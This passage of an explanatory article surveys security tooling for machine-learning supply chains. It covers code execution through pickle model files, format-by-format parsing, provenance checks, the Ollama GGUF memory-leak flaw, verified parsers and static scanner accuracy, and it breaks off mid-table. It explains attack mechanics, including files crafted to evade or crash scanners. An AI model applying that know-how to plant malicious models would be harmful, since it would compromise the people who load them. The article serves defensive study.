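# AI security posture management for machine-learning supply chains: parsing model files, validating provenance and confining execution

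## What AI security posture management is and what it is asked to do

AI security posture management (AI-SPM) is a class of security tools that keep a running inventory of an organisation's AI systems and check them for weaknesses. Typical findings are a training dataset open to the internet, a model from an unknown publisher, or a service account with more access than it needs. Security companies have sold tools under that name since at least November 2023.

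One weakness is the model itself. Organisations often download models that someone else trained, and some model files can run code on the computer that opens them. A malicious file can therefore take over its host before the model is even used. Three capabilities address this threat. *Parsing* means reading a model file's structure without executing the file or building the model. *Provenance validation* means checking who vouched for the file, whether its bytes are unchanged, and whether the record of how it was made is true. *Confinement* means enforcing limits on what the process that loads or runs the model can reach, whatever code it runs. Whether a posture tool should supply all three depends a good deal on how the term is defined, and vendors define it differently.

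### From a public hub to a running service

A trained model is mostly a very large set of numbers called weights. People download it as a bundle of files called the model artifact, which holds the weights, a configuration file that describes the model's architecture, a tokenizer that cuts text into the units the model works on, sometimes an adapter (a small set of extra weights that fits the model to a task), and sometimes program code.

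Training a large language model costs so much that most organisations acquire one instead. They then run it "with little or no method of determining the risks", according to the *SAFE-AI Full Report* from MITRE, a US non-profit that also catalogues attacks on AI systems.

A model usually reaches production in four steps. First, a developer picks a model from a model hub (a public site such as Hugging Face) or an internal registry (the organisation's own store of models). The developer then downloads its files to a laptop, a server or a container image (an application packaged with everything it needs to run). Next, a framework such as PyTorch loads the files and rebuilds the model in memory. Finally, a serving process keeps the model in memory and answers requests, usually over a network. Teams also copy downloaded models into the internal registry for others to use, so one download can end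 up on many machines.

The third step is the dangerous one. Writing a model from memory to a file is serialization, and rebuilding it from the file is deserialization. Some common formats hold more than numbers and labels, so rebuilding the model involves more than copying values into place. The best known is pickle, Python's general object format, whose files are instructions that can call functions when loaded. *Malicious Models*, a tutorial from the security-training firm 8kSec, says that a PyTorch checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) in this format "is not data; it is a program". When a developer loads a malicious checkpoint, the attacker's code runs with the developer's privileges.

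Those privileges can be considerable. Data scientists' notebooks often contain credentials and sample data, and a serving process may have an identity that lets it read customer records. A model that carries hostile code can still load and perform as advertised, which leaves the developer little reason to look further.

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a joint guide by the security agencies of eight countries available from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, describes several ways to attack the supply chain besides pickle files. Attackers can put code into a script that runs after installation, or into a preprocessing routine that ships with the model. They can also hide pieces of malware in the weights or metadata, where antivirus software does not usually look, and have them reassembled when someone loads or runs the model. Several major AI libraries have had critical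 flaws that allowed deserialization attacks, which could go as far as giving attackers full remote control of the machine. In 2024 attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it also installed cryptocurrency-mining malware. The guide also cites research from 2025 in which malicious model files kept appearing on popular sharing platforms without triggering the platforms' security checks.

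The same guide deals at length with poisoning, where an attacker alters a model so that it performs badly or responds to a hidden trigger. Poisoning does harm through the model's answers, so it is a separate problem from malicious model files, which attack the computer even if nobody ever queries the model.

### Security posture, from cloud to AI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *security posture* in its glossary as the security status of an enterprise's networks, information and systems, based on the resources and capabilities the enterprise has for defending them and for reacting as the situation changes. Posture in this sense is a condition, whereas events such as an attack in progress have traditionally been handled by different tools.

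Posture management products were first developed for cloud computing. A company that rents computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google controls them through many settings, and one wrong setting can expose a private storage bucket to the public internet. Cloud security posture management (CSPM) tools continually compare these settings with a benchmark and report any that deviate from it. Rapid7's *What Is Cloud Security Posture Management (CSPM)?* (2019) quotes the research firm Gartner, which recommends buying such a tool because nearly all successful attacks on cloud services came from customers' own misconfiguration, mismanagement and mistakes.

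Cloud security posture management was earlier called Cloud Infrastructure Security Posture Assessment. Rapid7 explains that "assessment" became "management" as the tools moved from mostly reporting problems to automating part of the response, including some repairs. AI-SPM inherited both the "posture management" name and the question of whether a tool only reports problems or also acts on them.

Wiz (2023), a cloud security company, made the earliest dated announcement of AI-SPM among the vendors discussed here, on 16 November 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Wiz adds AI security to its cloud protection line* (2023) reported the launch the same day. Wiz claimed to be the first to include AI-SPM in a cloud-native application protection platform (CNAPP), a bundle of cloud security tools sold together. This does not show that Wiz coined the term, which someone else may well have used earlier.

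The first product was essentially a cloud posture tool applied to AI. Wiz's launch post listed an inventory of AI services, libraries and development kits, which it called an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM), and checks for misconfigured AI services, such as an unencrypted model endpoint on Amazon's SageMaker or a Google notebook with a public internet address. The product also detected sensitive training data, analysed attack paths (the chains of weaknesses that lead from an exposed system to something valuable) and ranked the results on a dashboard. The post mentions supply-chain attacks on models as a risk, but none of the listed features parses a model file or confines the process that loads one. Nine months later, Palo Alto Networks' *AI-SPM Now Generally Available* (2024) still described AI-SPM as "an emerging category of tools".

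### What vendors mean by the term now

The narrowest current definition of AI-SPM comes from *What is AI SPM?* (Stahi, 2025; revision dated November 2026), a guide for the cloud security company Upwind. The guide describes AI-SPM as "a posture discipline, not a runtime blocker". Under this definition, AI-SPM finds AI assets and assesses how they are set up, what they connect to and who can reach them, while another kind of product stops attacks in progress.

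Other vendors define AI-SPM more broadly. CrowdStrike's *What is AI security posture management (AI-SPM)?* lists runtime detection as a key component alongside the inventory. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)?* includes continuous monitoring of users' prompts and the model's outputs. Vectra AI's *AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)* describes a cycle of discovering, classifying, testing, monitoring and reporting, and adds policy enforcement and automated repair.

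| Definition from | While systems run | Action on findings | Model files and their origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz, at launch in 2023 | None listed | Ranks risks for staff to fix | Inventory of AI services and libraries |
| Stahi | Watches for drift from a baseline; leaves live detection to another category | Automates safe fixes, such as closing a public storage bucket | Checks source and provenance; leaves scanning for malicious code to another category |
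| CrowdStrike | Detects misuse and abnormal activity in real time | Applies security settings at deployment | Looks for models, and signs of poisoning, in container images |
| Palo Alto Networks | Monitors prompts and outputs; hardens models against distorted inputs | Starts response workflows | Tracks versions and provenance |
| Vectra AI | Monitors data flows, inputs, outputs and agents' actions | Enforces policy; replaces exposed keys | AI-BOM with model lineage |

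The sources also disagree about adversarial testing. Vectra AI makes it one of its five phases, while Stahi lists the idea that AI-SPM is red teaming (deliberate attack by friendly testers) among common misconceptions. Stahi's narrower definition is not entirely consistent, because it rules out runtime blocking but includes policy enforcement among a platform's core capabilities, along with comparing each agent's behaviour to a normal baseline.

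These are marketing pages, so they are evidence only of what the companies say. Their definitions also closely match how they package their products. Upwind sells live detection and response as a separate module, and its definition of AI-SPM excludes live detection. CrowdStrike offers runtime protection for certain model containers as part of AI-SPM, and its definition includes it. Vectra AI lists five security incidents with the AI-SPM control that "would have prevented" each one, but provides no test or reconstruction to support the claim.

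The definitions all include an inventory, checks on configuration and access, and some attention to where an AI system's parts come from. A workable definition of AI-SPM is therefore tools that continuously inventory AI assets and check their configuration, exposure and supply-chain risk.

"Runtime" protection can mean either monitoring or confinement. On the vendors' pages, it mostly means monitoring a model's inputs and outputs and what an AI agent does with its tools. Confinement restricts system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file or make a network connection. A confined process cannot open a forbidden file even if the attempt looks normal. None of the five definitions in the table includes this kind of confinement for the process that loads a model, so a buyer cannot assume that "runtime protection" provides it.

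### What governments and standards bodies ask for

The most detailed official advice on the model supply chain is the eight-country guide, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published on 16 October 2025. The Centre revised it in March 2026 with seven partner agencies, from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, lists the guide among its own information sheets in *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance*, dated 13 March 2026, which can obscure its Australian origin. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the revision's new material on supply-chain integrity assessments, quarantining and testing outside data, and testing how models perform.

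In the guidance published by the New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre, the agencies recommend model file formats that cannot execute code or that hold only weights, and loading options that reject anything else. They see few significant downsides to these measures and advise using them wherever possible. They also suggest scanning models for malicious content, but warn that the effectiveness of scanners "can be hard to verify" and that users should assess them before relying on them.

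The agencies cover origin in the most detail. They advise organisations to prefer reputable sources but to treat everything from the web as untrusted. They also ask for an AI-BOM, a registry of the specific versions that the organisation has tested and approved, and checksums, cryptographic hashes and digital signatures to verify that a model is intact. They acknowledge that a hash confirms only that a file matches what the source published and cannot reveal changes made before publication.

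The agencies say much less about confinement. They recommend least privilege for AI software, meaning only the permissions its task requires, and they want outside data held on dedicated isolated systems until it has passed tests. They do not extend this quarantine to models, and they do not recommend loading an untrusted model inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment from which code cannot reach the rest of the machine. The omission is curious because their document clearly describes what loading a model can do.

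Section 1512 of the annual defence authorisation act separately requires the Defense Department to establish a cybersecurity and governance policy for all the AI and machine-learning systems it uses. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which describes this requirement, names risks including counterfeit parts, data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorised access. The section requires a policy but does not specify what a tool must do.

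NIST comes closest to naming all three capabilities. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls from which US agencies and many companies choose. An overlay selects controls from that catalogue for a particular use and adds advice. In January 2026, NIST circulated an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, the kind that forecasts machine failures or ranks job applicants (NIST, 2026). The outline works through a few controls as examples. For vulnerability scanning, NIST asks organisations to consider how to adapt their existing tools to machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries and model artifacts. For least privilege, it suggests restricting each service account to specific datasets, model artifacts and computing resources.

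NIST then gives a longer list of candidate controls, including Provenance, Component Authenticity, software and information integrity, Malicious Code Protection, Process Isolation, and a control that restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. It gives only their titles and doesn't explain how any of them would apply to a model file. Process Isolation, for instance, could mean strictly confining the loader or something much more ordinary.

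NIST planned to issue the first drafts for public comment by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027. In October the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only an August 2025 concept paper and the January outline. The project was previously called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. Its name changed after an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

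The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security standards for cloud computing, has released version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* reports that the framework has 247 control objectives in 18 domains. Each objective states a result to achieve and leaves the choice of tool to the organisation. A new domain, Model Security, has 13 controls that cover model integrity, protection of weights and the security of inference (running a trained model to get answers). The release includes a 320-question assessment form that organisations can complete about themselves or send to a supplier, and it distinguishes the duties of model providers, cloud providers, application builders and customers.

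Neither the eight agencies nor NIST's outline mentions AI-SPM. They call for scanning, verified origin and limited privileges, with varying strength, but don't specify whether one product should handle all three.

### The argument in premises

The case for giving posture tools all three jobs therefore has to be assembled from several places, and it is set out in order below.

1. Loading a model file can execute code that the file's maker, or someone who altered it, has chosen.
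2. General cloud posture tools and vulnerability scanners do not read model files, so they cannot tell a harmful file from a harmless one.
3. Tools that do read model files catch some attacks and miss others.
4. Because inspection misses some attacks, an organisation must also check where each file came from and whether it arrived unaltered.
5. Because a genuine, unaltered file can still be harmful, the organisation must also limit the damage that the process loading it can do.
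6. AI-SPM tools already record which models an organisation has, where they run and what they can reach, so they are the right place for parsing, provenance validation and confinement.

Premises 1 and 3 have official backing in the agencies' account of serialisation attacks and of malicious files that passed platform checks. Premise 2 has weaker support. The agencies make the point about antivirus software and hidden malware. Stahi makes a related point about cloud posture tools, which register a storage bucket and a computing instance but not the AI system they form together, though a company selling a rival product has reason to stress this gap. Premises 4 and 5 apply defence in depth, the ordinary security practice of adding a second barrier in case the first fails, which the agencies recommend by name.

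Premise 6 differs from the others because it concerns how work is divided between products. It can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, the posture tool itself parses the files, verifies the signatures and imposes the limits. On the weak reading, other software does those things, and the posture tool checks that a scan took place before the model entered the registry, that the signature matched and that the serving container has no route to the internet.

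The weak reading fits every definition in the table, but the strong reading requires more than an inventory tool can ordinarily do, especially for confinement. Wiz's original product was agentless, meaning it installed no software on the machines it examined. Such a tool can read a container's settings from outside and report that they are too loose, but it can't block a system call because it runs nothing on the machine.

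## Parsing model files: what the formats contain

A parser can extract the names and sizes of the weight arrays in a PyTorch checkpoint, and list the Python functions the file would call, without running it. In a separate step, a person or a tool decides whether the listed functions are normal for such a file or point to an attack. Loading the file calls those functions and produces a working model in memory.

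A static scanner judges a model file from its contents without loading it. It can miss an attack because its rules are poor or because its parser stopped before reaching the malicious part of the file. Improving the rules doesn't help in the second case.

A parser has to look for different things in different model formats. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes an analysis tool that supports 36 formats from 17 machine-learning frameworks. Pickle is the format to understand first because, according to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), almost all the malicious models discovered on Hugging Face used it.

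### Pickle as a small program

The instructions in a pickle file run on a simple virtual machine built into Python. The machine keeps a stack of objects, and each instruction adds to the top or takes from it. Most instructions push a number or a piece of text. A few import a Python function or class by name, and others call whatever has been imported. In Python, anything a program can call this way is a *callable*.

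Pickle needs function calls because it can save almost any Python object, including instances of classes that programmers define themselves. A class can define a `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and the arguments needed to rebuild the object. Python writes the function's name and the arguments into the file when it saves the object, then imports and calls that function when it loads the file. Ordinary pickle does not restrict which function the file can name. Kellas and colleagues explain that an attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands.

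As a harmless example, suppose a developer uses version 2 of pickle to save an ordered dictionary (a table of names and values that keeps its entries in order) whose two entries set "layers" to 2 and "width" to 64. The file contains the instructions below, along with a few, omitted here, that only label objects for later reuse.

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
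| `PROTO 2` | Sets the pickle version | Empty |
| `GLOBAL collections OrderedDict` | Imports the class `OrderedDict` from Python's `collections` module and pushes it | The class |
| `EMPTY_TUPLE` | Pushes an empty list of arguments | The class, no arguments |
| `REDUCE` | Removes both, calls the class with those arguments and pushes the result | An empty dictionary |
| `MARK` | Pushes a marker | Dictionary, marker |
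| `BINUNICODE "layers"` | Pushes the text | Dictionary, marker, "layers" |
| `BININT1 2` | Pushes the number | Dictionary, marker, "layers", 2 |
| `BINUNICODE "width"` | Pushes the text | Dictionary, marker, "layers", 2, "width" |
| `BININT1 64` | Pushes the number | Dictionary, marker, "layers", 2, "width", 64 |
| `SETITEMS` | Removes everything down to the marker and stores it in the dictionary as pairs | Dictionary with two entries |
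| `STOP` | Returns the top object to the program that loaded the file | Empty |

A parser can go through the same eleven instructions using a stack of descriptions instead of real objects. At `GLOBAL` it records the name `collections.OrderedDict` without importing anything. At `REDUCE` it records a call to that class with no arguments and pushes a placeholder for the result. At `STOP` its report is complete and lists one callable, called once with no arguments, and two entries added to the result. If the file had named a function that runs system commands, the parser would have reported that name without running the command.

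Newer versions of pickle have an instruction called `STACK_GLOBAL`, which takes the name of the callable from the stack, so a parser has to track the stack's contents to identify the callable. Searching the file for `GLOBAL` would be easier but less reliable.

Kellas and colleagues used fickling, an open-source tool that traces pickle files without running them, on the 1,500 most popular repositories in their survey that offered models only as pickle. They got results for 1,426, or about 95%. In the other 74, either the models failed to download or fickling failed to trace them.

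A list of callables is often not enough to tell whether a model file is safe. Nearly every PyTorch checkpoint calls a function to rebuild each weight array when it loads, so the presence of a call is weak evidence of an attack. The list also contains only the names in the file. A function with a harmless name may call a dangerous one, and the parser can't detect that without the function's source code.

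### What each format holds

PyTorch has saved checkpoints as ZIP archives by default since 2020. One entry is a pickle file that describes the structure of the saved object. The weights are stored as raw numbers in separate entries, which the pickle refers to by label. Almost all of a multi-gigabyte checkpoint is therefore plain data, and the part that can run code is often tiny. A tool has to open the archive, find every pickle and list the callables each one references.

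Older PyTorch checkpoints consist of several pickles written one after another, followed by the raw weights, with no enclosing archive. A parser must therefore continue after the first pickle ends. PyTorch's TorchScript format stores the model's code in a restricted form of Python inside a ZIP archive. Kellas and colleagues list it among the formats that permit executable content at loading.

Joblib is the usual way to save models from scikit-learn, a library for classical methods such as decision trees. It's a variant of pickle that handles large arrays efficiently by writing their raw bytes into the instruction stream. A parser written for standard pickle will try to read those bytes as instructions and fail to find where the real instructions resume. Joblib can also compress the file, which the parser must then decompress before looking for callables.

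Keras, a library for building neural networks, has two formats. The older `.h5` file uses HDF5, a general scientific format for storing arrays, with a text description of the model's layers attached. The newer `.keras` file is a ZIP archive with the description and the weights in separate entries. Most layers are standard types that Keras already has code for. The most important exception is the Lambda layer, which holds a Python function supplied by the model's author. Keras stores that function in the file as compiled code. The description can also name custom classes for the loader to import.

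Bosch AIShield, a security vendor, lists malicious layers as a risk for both `.h5` and `.keras` files in its *AI/ML Supply Chain Risk Mapping*. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (Nabeel and Starov, 2025) treats attacks through Lambda layers as increasingly impractical because TensorFlow has moved to a safer format, but that seems too optimistic for organisations that still accept Keras files. A parser should extract each layer's class and source module, along with any embedded function. HDF5 arrays can store their values in a separate file, so the parser also needs to report any external path.

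The safer format that Nabeel and Starov have in mind is TensorFlow's SavedModel, a folder containing the weights and a graph, the network of operations that the model performs on its inputs. It does not store Python functions the way a Lambda layer does. But some of TensorFlow's thousands of operations read files, write files or use the network. Nabeel and Starov point out that TensorFlow's own security documentation describes models as programs.

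The two researchers had an AI system search the source code of TensorFlow 2.18.0 for operations that a saved model can contain and an attacker could misuse, then checked examples by hand. They found operations that can read and write files and send and receive data. Some of these are meant for debugging or printing, and their names barely hint at the risk. These operations can run when the model answers a request, so loading the model without incident is weak evidence that it is safe. A tool needs the complete list of operations in the graph, along with any file paths and network addresses they take as inputs.

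ONNX is a format for moving models between frameworks. It also contains a graph, but its standard operations are mostly mathematical and give no direct network access. A model can also use custom operations, which need compiled code that the user has to install separately. Large ONNX models keep their weights in other files and refer to them by path, which is a problem if the loading software accepts paths outside the model's folder. Kellas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that SavedModel and ONNX both permitted operations that someone could abuse in specific settings, but that nobody had observed a real attack through either format.

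GGUF, released in August 2023, is a single-file format for running language models efficiently. The file starts with a short identifying code, a version number, and counts of the metadata entries and weight arrays. The metadata comes next, followed by a list of each weight array's name, shape, number type and position, and then the weights. GGUF has no instruction for calling a function, but its metadata can include a chat template, a small script that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. The template can contain loops and conditions, which the software running the model has to evaluate. If the software evaluates a hostile template without restrictions, the template may be able to reach the rest of the program. Tools should therefore extract the template, and they should also check the declared sizes and positions.

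Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, is simpler still. The first eight bytes give the length of a text header, which lists each array's number type, shape, and start and end byte positions. The rest of the file is weights. A parser can check these positions exactly. For example, an array of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers at two bytes each takes up 2,000,000 bytes, so its start and end positions must be that far apart, and both must lie inside the file. Kellas and colleagues note that independent auditors have examined the format and that people consider it secure.

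Bosch AIShield lists two risks for safetensors. A file can be malformed, and when a large model is split across several files, the index that names them could contain a path leading elsewhere. The rest of the model artifact also needs attention, because a folder with safetensors weights can contain Python scripts or an old pickle copy of the same model.

| Format | Plain data | What can lead to execution or file access | What a tool must extract |
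|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch (ZIP and older) | Raw weights | Pickle instructions; TorchScript code | Every pickle and its callables; any stored code |
| Joblib | Raw arrays | Pickle instructions around the arrays | Callables, after decompression |
| Keras `.h5` and `.keras` | Weights, layer settings | Lambda layers, custom classes, links to other files | Layer classes and modules, embedded functions, outside paths |
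| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights | Graph operations that use files or the network | All operations, with paths and addresses |
| ONNX | Weights | Custom operations, paths to outside weights | Operation types, outside paths |
| GGUF | Weights, most metadata | Chat template; errors in the reading software | Template, declared sizes and positions |
| Safetensors | Weights, text header | Errors in the reading software; file names in the index | Header length, array positions, index paths |

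### How common the formats are

Kellas and colleagues measured formats on Hugging Face at ten points over about two years, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. The first measurement covered 2,296 repositories and the last, in March 2025, covered 16,661. In the last, 44.9% contained at least one pickle model, in line with earlier estimates of 41% to 55%. They put the share of models available only as pickle at 21%, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. More than 500 of these models came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel, so a policy of trusting large publishers would not keep pickle out.

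People downloaded repositories containing pickle files over 2.1 billion times a month, and the number was still growing. About 1.7 billion of those downloads were of repositories that also offered a safetensors copy. Download counts don't record which copy the user loaded, so the 2.1 billion figure overstates how much pickle people run. The 400 million monthly downloads of pickle-only repositories are a firmer minimum. Repositories with only safetensors or only GGUF had far fewer downloads than those with pickle.

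These figures are more than a year and a half old, and the balance may have shifted. The researchers expected pickle to remain a risk for the next few years because PyTorch is still the main framework for developing models and converting between formats causes compatibility problems. They also identified formats by file extension, which is reasonable for counting thousands of repositories but not reliable enough for a security tool.

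### Why a scanner and a framework can disagree

Several model file formats share extensions, so an extension doesn't always identify the format. Ali and Case give the example of `.bin`, which can be a pickle inside a ZIP archive, a TorchScript archive or a bare pickle. Bosch AIShield's table lists `.ckpt` as a checkpoint from either TensorFlow or PyTorch. A tool that picks its parser by extension will sometimes pick the wrong one and miss anything of interest in the file.

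Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, first checks any configuration files supplied with the model, since these often name the framework. It then checks the extension and, if this fits several formats, the file's first bytes, where many formats have a fixed signature. These bytes may not identify the format either, because one file can match the signatures of several formats. ModelShield flags such files, along with embedded executable programs, descriptions that don't match the detected framework, and model files smaller than one kilobyte, which are probably too small to hold a real model. The size rule is only a hint, since the ordered dictionary above is harmless and takes up less than 100 bytes.

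A model may be in a ZIP archive inside another archive, with compression on top, and each layer needs its own reader. A parser must also limit how far it unpacks, because a small compressed file can expand to fill a disk. If it stops at that limit, part of the file may remain unexamined.

The hardest problem is that a scanner and a framework may interpret the same bytes differently, because they are separate programs written by different people. Frameworks tend to tolerate errors, since their users want old or slightly damaged files to load. A scanner may be stricter and stop at an error that the framework ignores. Ali and Case report that attackers can exploit this with files that break a scanner's parser but still load normally. Where a format allows more than one way to read a file, the two programs may also read it differently, and the scanner then examines contents that the framework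 never uses.

The framework's reading of a model file matters most, because the framework runs it. One response is to build the scanner on the framework's own parsing code. This reduces disagreement between the scanner and the framework, but only if both use the same version of that code, and it is unsuitable when the code also executes what it reads. Ali and Case argue that supporting every possible loading path creates an endless maintenance burden, because frameworks keep changing.

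A simpler precaution is to treat a parsing failure as a separate result. An admission gate, which decides whether a file may enter a trusted environment, can hold back any file that its parser could not read to the end. This will stop some legitimate models, but if the gate reports "no problems found" after a parsing error, an attacker can get a malicious file admitted by causing that error.

### A data-only format with an unsafe parser

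A GGUF file contains no callables for a parser to list, but in 2026 an attacker could use a malformed one to extract secrets from a server running Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machines. Cyera, the security company that discovered the flaw, explains how it worked in its advisory *Bleeding Llama* (2026).

A user can upload a GGUF file to Ollama and have it create a model. Ollama may quantize the weights in the process, converting them to less precise numbers that need less memory. When it did this, it took the size of each array from the file without checking it. If the file declared far more data than it contained, Ollama read past the end of the data into other parts of the program's memory and saved what it read in the new model. The attacker could then use Ollama's normal publishing function to send the model to their own server.

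The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2026-7482, with a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* classes the flaw as an important information-disclosure vulnerability. The leaked memory could include passwords for other services, the hidden instructions given to models, and other users' conversations. Ollama's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1 by checking that each array's position plus its size does not exceed the length of the file. A 10-kilobyte file that declares a one-megabyte array fails that check.

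Cyera and GCVE differ on how exposed Ollama's users were. Cyera writes that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default and requires no password, and counts about 300,000 servers reachable from the internet. According to GCVE, Ollama accepts connections only from the same machine by default, but many people use a documented option that opens it to the network. GCVE repeats this default in its advice on workarounds, so Cyera's description probably fits common deployments better than a fresh installation. Both agree that many servers were open to the internet.

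The attack leaked data but did not let the attacker run code, and it required access to the server. A developer who only downloaded the malformed file would have lost nothing unless the resulting model went back to the attacker. Even so, the case shows that although a data-only format removes the instructions from the file, the program that reads it must still handle the data safely. The affected code is in Go, which normally stops a program from reading beyond its data, but GCVE describes this read as unsafe.

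A scanner that only looks for dangerous functions would have found nothing wrong with the file, but comparing the declared sizes with the file's real length would have caught the problem. Scanners also read hostile files, so if their developers make the same mistake, the attack affects the machine running the scanner.

GCVE gives 25 February 2026 as the date the flaw became public, but the entry did not appear until 4 May. For almost ten weeks, a posture tool that checks installed software versions against such entries could not have flagged the flaw.

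### Whether verified parsers are now practical

Formal verification aims to prove that a parser behaves properly on every possible file, not just the ones someone tested, with a computer checking each step of the proof. Until recently, verifying a single program took experts years. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026), the company and its partner Theorem report that the model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

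Fuzz tests are small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 of these programs will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks. The proofs cover only the parts of a library that a test exercises, so other parts may still have bugs.

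OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser.

Neither EconoTimes nor OpenNET names a library that reads model files. The closest software OpenNET mentions is the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library that Claude proved follows its published specification. Verified decompression would be useful for opening archives, but a verified reader for GGUF or safetensors would take further work.

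Those two formats look like good candidates. Ollama read past the end of the data, which is the kind of memory error these proofs rule out. Most models are much larger than 64 megabytes, but their headers, the part that needs careful parsing, usually are not. The proofs' other assumptions are harder to meet. Anthropic's proofs assume a single-threaded program with no separately loaded libraries, running on a RISC-V processor, which few servers use. Ollama's server does many things at once on ordinary processors.

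The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), dated 30 October, presents a machine-checked proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most servers. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. Because the work is on compiled programs, the proof does not depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

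Even a program that has been proved correct depends on software that hasn't. The blog kirancodes.me discusses lean-zip, a version of zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in the programming language Lean. The blogger then tested it heavily with Claude's help. According to the results quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the program's own code. The testing did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the support software that every Lean program depends on. The results are very good for the verified code, but the bugs are a reason to run even a verified parser with limited privileges.

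A parser that never crashes can still misread a file, by overlooking a callable or interpreting an archive differently from PyTorch. To rule that out, someone would have to specify exactly how the framework reads the file and prove that the parser does the same. OpenNET describes a related experiment in which Anthropic's team produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it matches the standard interpreter. The two agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and the differences were known edge cases. Pickle's instruction set is much smaller than Python, so a similar proof for a pickle parser seems feasible.

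Such a parser would give a scanner a dependable list of callables, but pickle files would still be unsafe to load. Pickle is designed to call functions named in the file, and even a verified loader would call them.

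## Static scanning: deciding whether a parsed file is dangerous

After a parser lists the functions a pickle file would call, a static scanner checks whether the file looks dangerous. Scan results are easy to misread because people want to know three different things: whether the file can run code, whether that code would do harm, and whether the scanner produced a verdict at all.

The questions of whether a file runs code and whether it does harm often have different answers. The ordered dictionary in the previous section runs code because it calls a Python class when it loads, but it does no harm. A scanner that crashes halfway through a file has answered neither question. Much of the disagreement between published tests of scanners comes from researchers scoring the same tools on different questions.

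### Denylists and allowlists

Most scanners judge a pickle file by the names of the functions it calls. A denylist forbids only the functions on it, while an allowlist forbids all functions except those on it. Both will flag a file that calls `os.system`, which runs operating-system commands. But if a file calls an obscure function from a scientific library, the denylist will let it through and the allowlist will flag it, whatever the function does.

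Four open-source scanners appear in most recent tests. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ModelScan, from Protect AI, as mainly a denylist tool. Fickling, the pickle tracer from the previous section, also works as a scanner and uses an allowlist. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded models, uses both kinds of list. ModelAudit uses a denylist, checks a file's structure and looks for patterns of known vulnerabilities.

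Fickling's default allowlist contains a few of Python's built-in types, such as `set` and `bool`. Almost every real model also needs functions from PyTorch, NumPy or another library, so Fickling flags it. A longer list would cause fewer false alarms, but someone would have to check each addition and update the list for new libraries.

Denylists have the opposite problem, because someone has to discover a dangerous function before anyone can forbid it. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from early 2025, when a newly disclosed flaw let attackers run code through Keras's supposedly safe `.keras` format. Hugging Face added detection rules from Protect AI that named the flaw, but other scanners on the site still missed examples of it weeks later. People who study a static scanner can also build files that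 get past it, and none of the four scanners caught all 29 published variants that Ali and Case tried.

Some functions have both legitimate and malicious uses, so neither an allowlist nor a denylist can always classify them correctly. Attackers use Python's `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, but image-recognition models in the YOLO family also use it when they load. A scanner that forbids `getattr` will flag harmless YOLO models, while one that permits it loses a possible sign of an attack.

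### Accuracy and decision coverage

In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) at eBay measured how often three scanners reached a verdict and, separately, how often the verdict was right. They made 170 synthetic pickle and PyTorch files and grouped them into 145 families so that renamed copies of a file would count only once. They labelled 70 families malicious and 65 benign. The other 10 families contained deliberately damaged files and had no label.

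Their measures use four counts. A true positive (TP) is a malicious family that the scanner flags, and a false positive (FP) is a benign family that it flags. A true negative (TN) is a benign family that it clears, and a false negative (FN) is a malicious family that it clears. The formulas are:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of malicious families flagged, among those that received a verdict.
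- Decision coverage = (TP + FP + TN + FN) / N, the share of families that received a verdict, where N is either all 145 families or the 135 labelled ones.

A family without a verdict doesn't count toward precision or recall, so a scanner can score perfectly on both by giving verdicts only on easy files.

| Result | ModelScan 0.8.6 | ModelAudit 0.2.52 | Fickling 0.1.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious families flagged | 22 | 70 | 60 |
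| Malicious families cleared | 0 | 0 | 0 |
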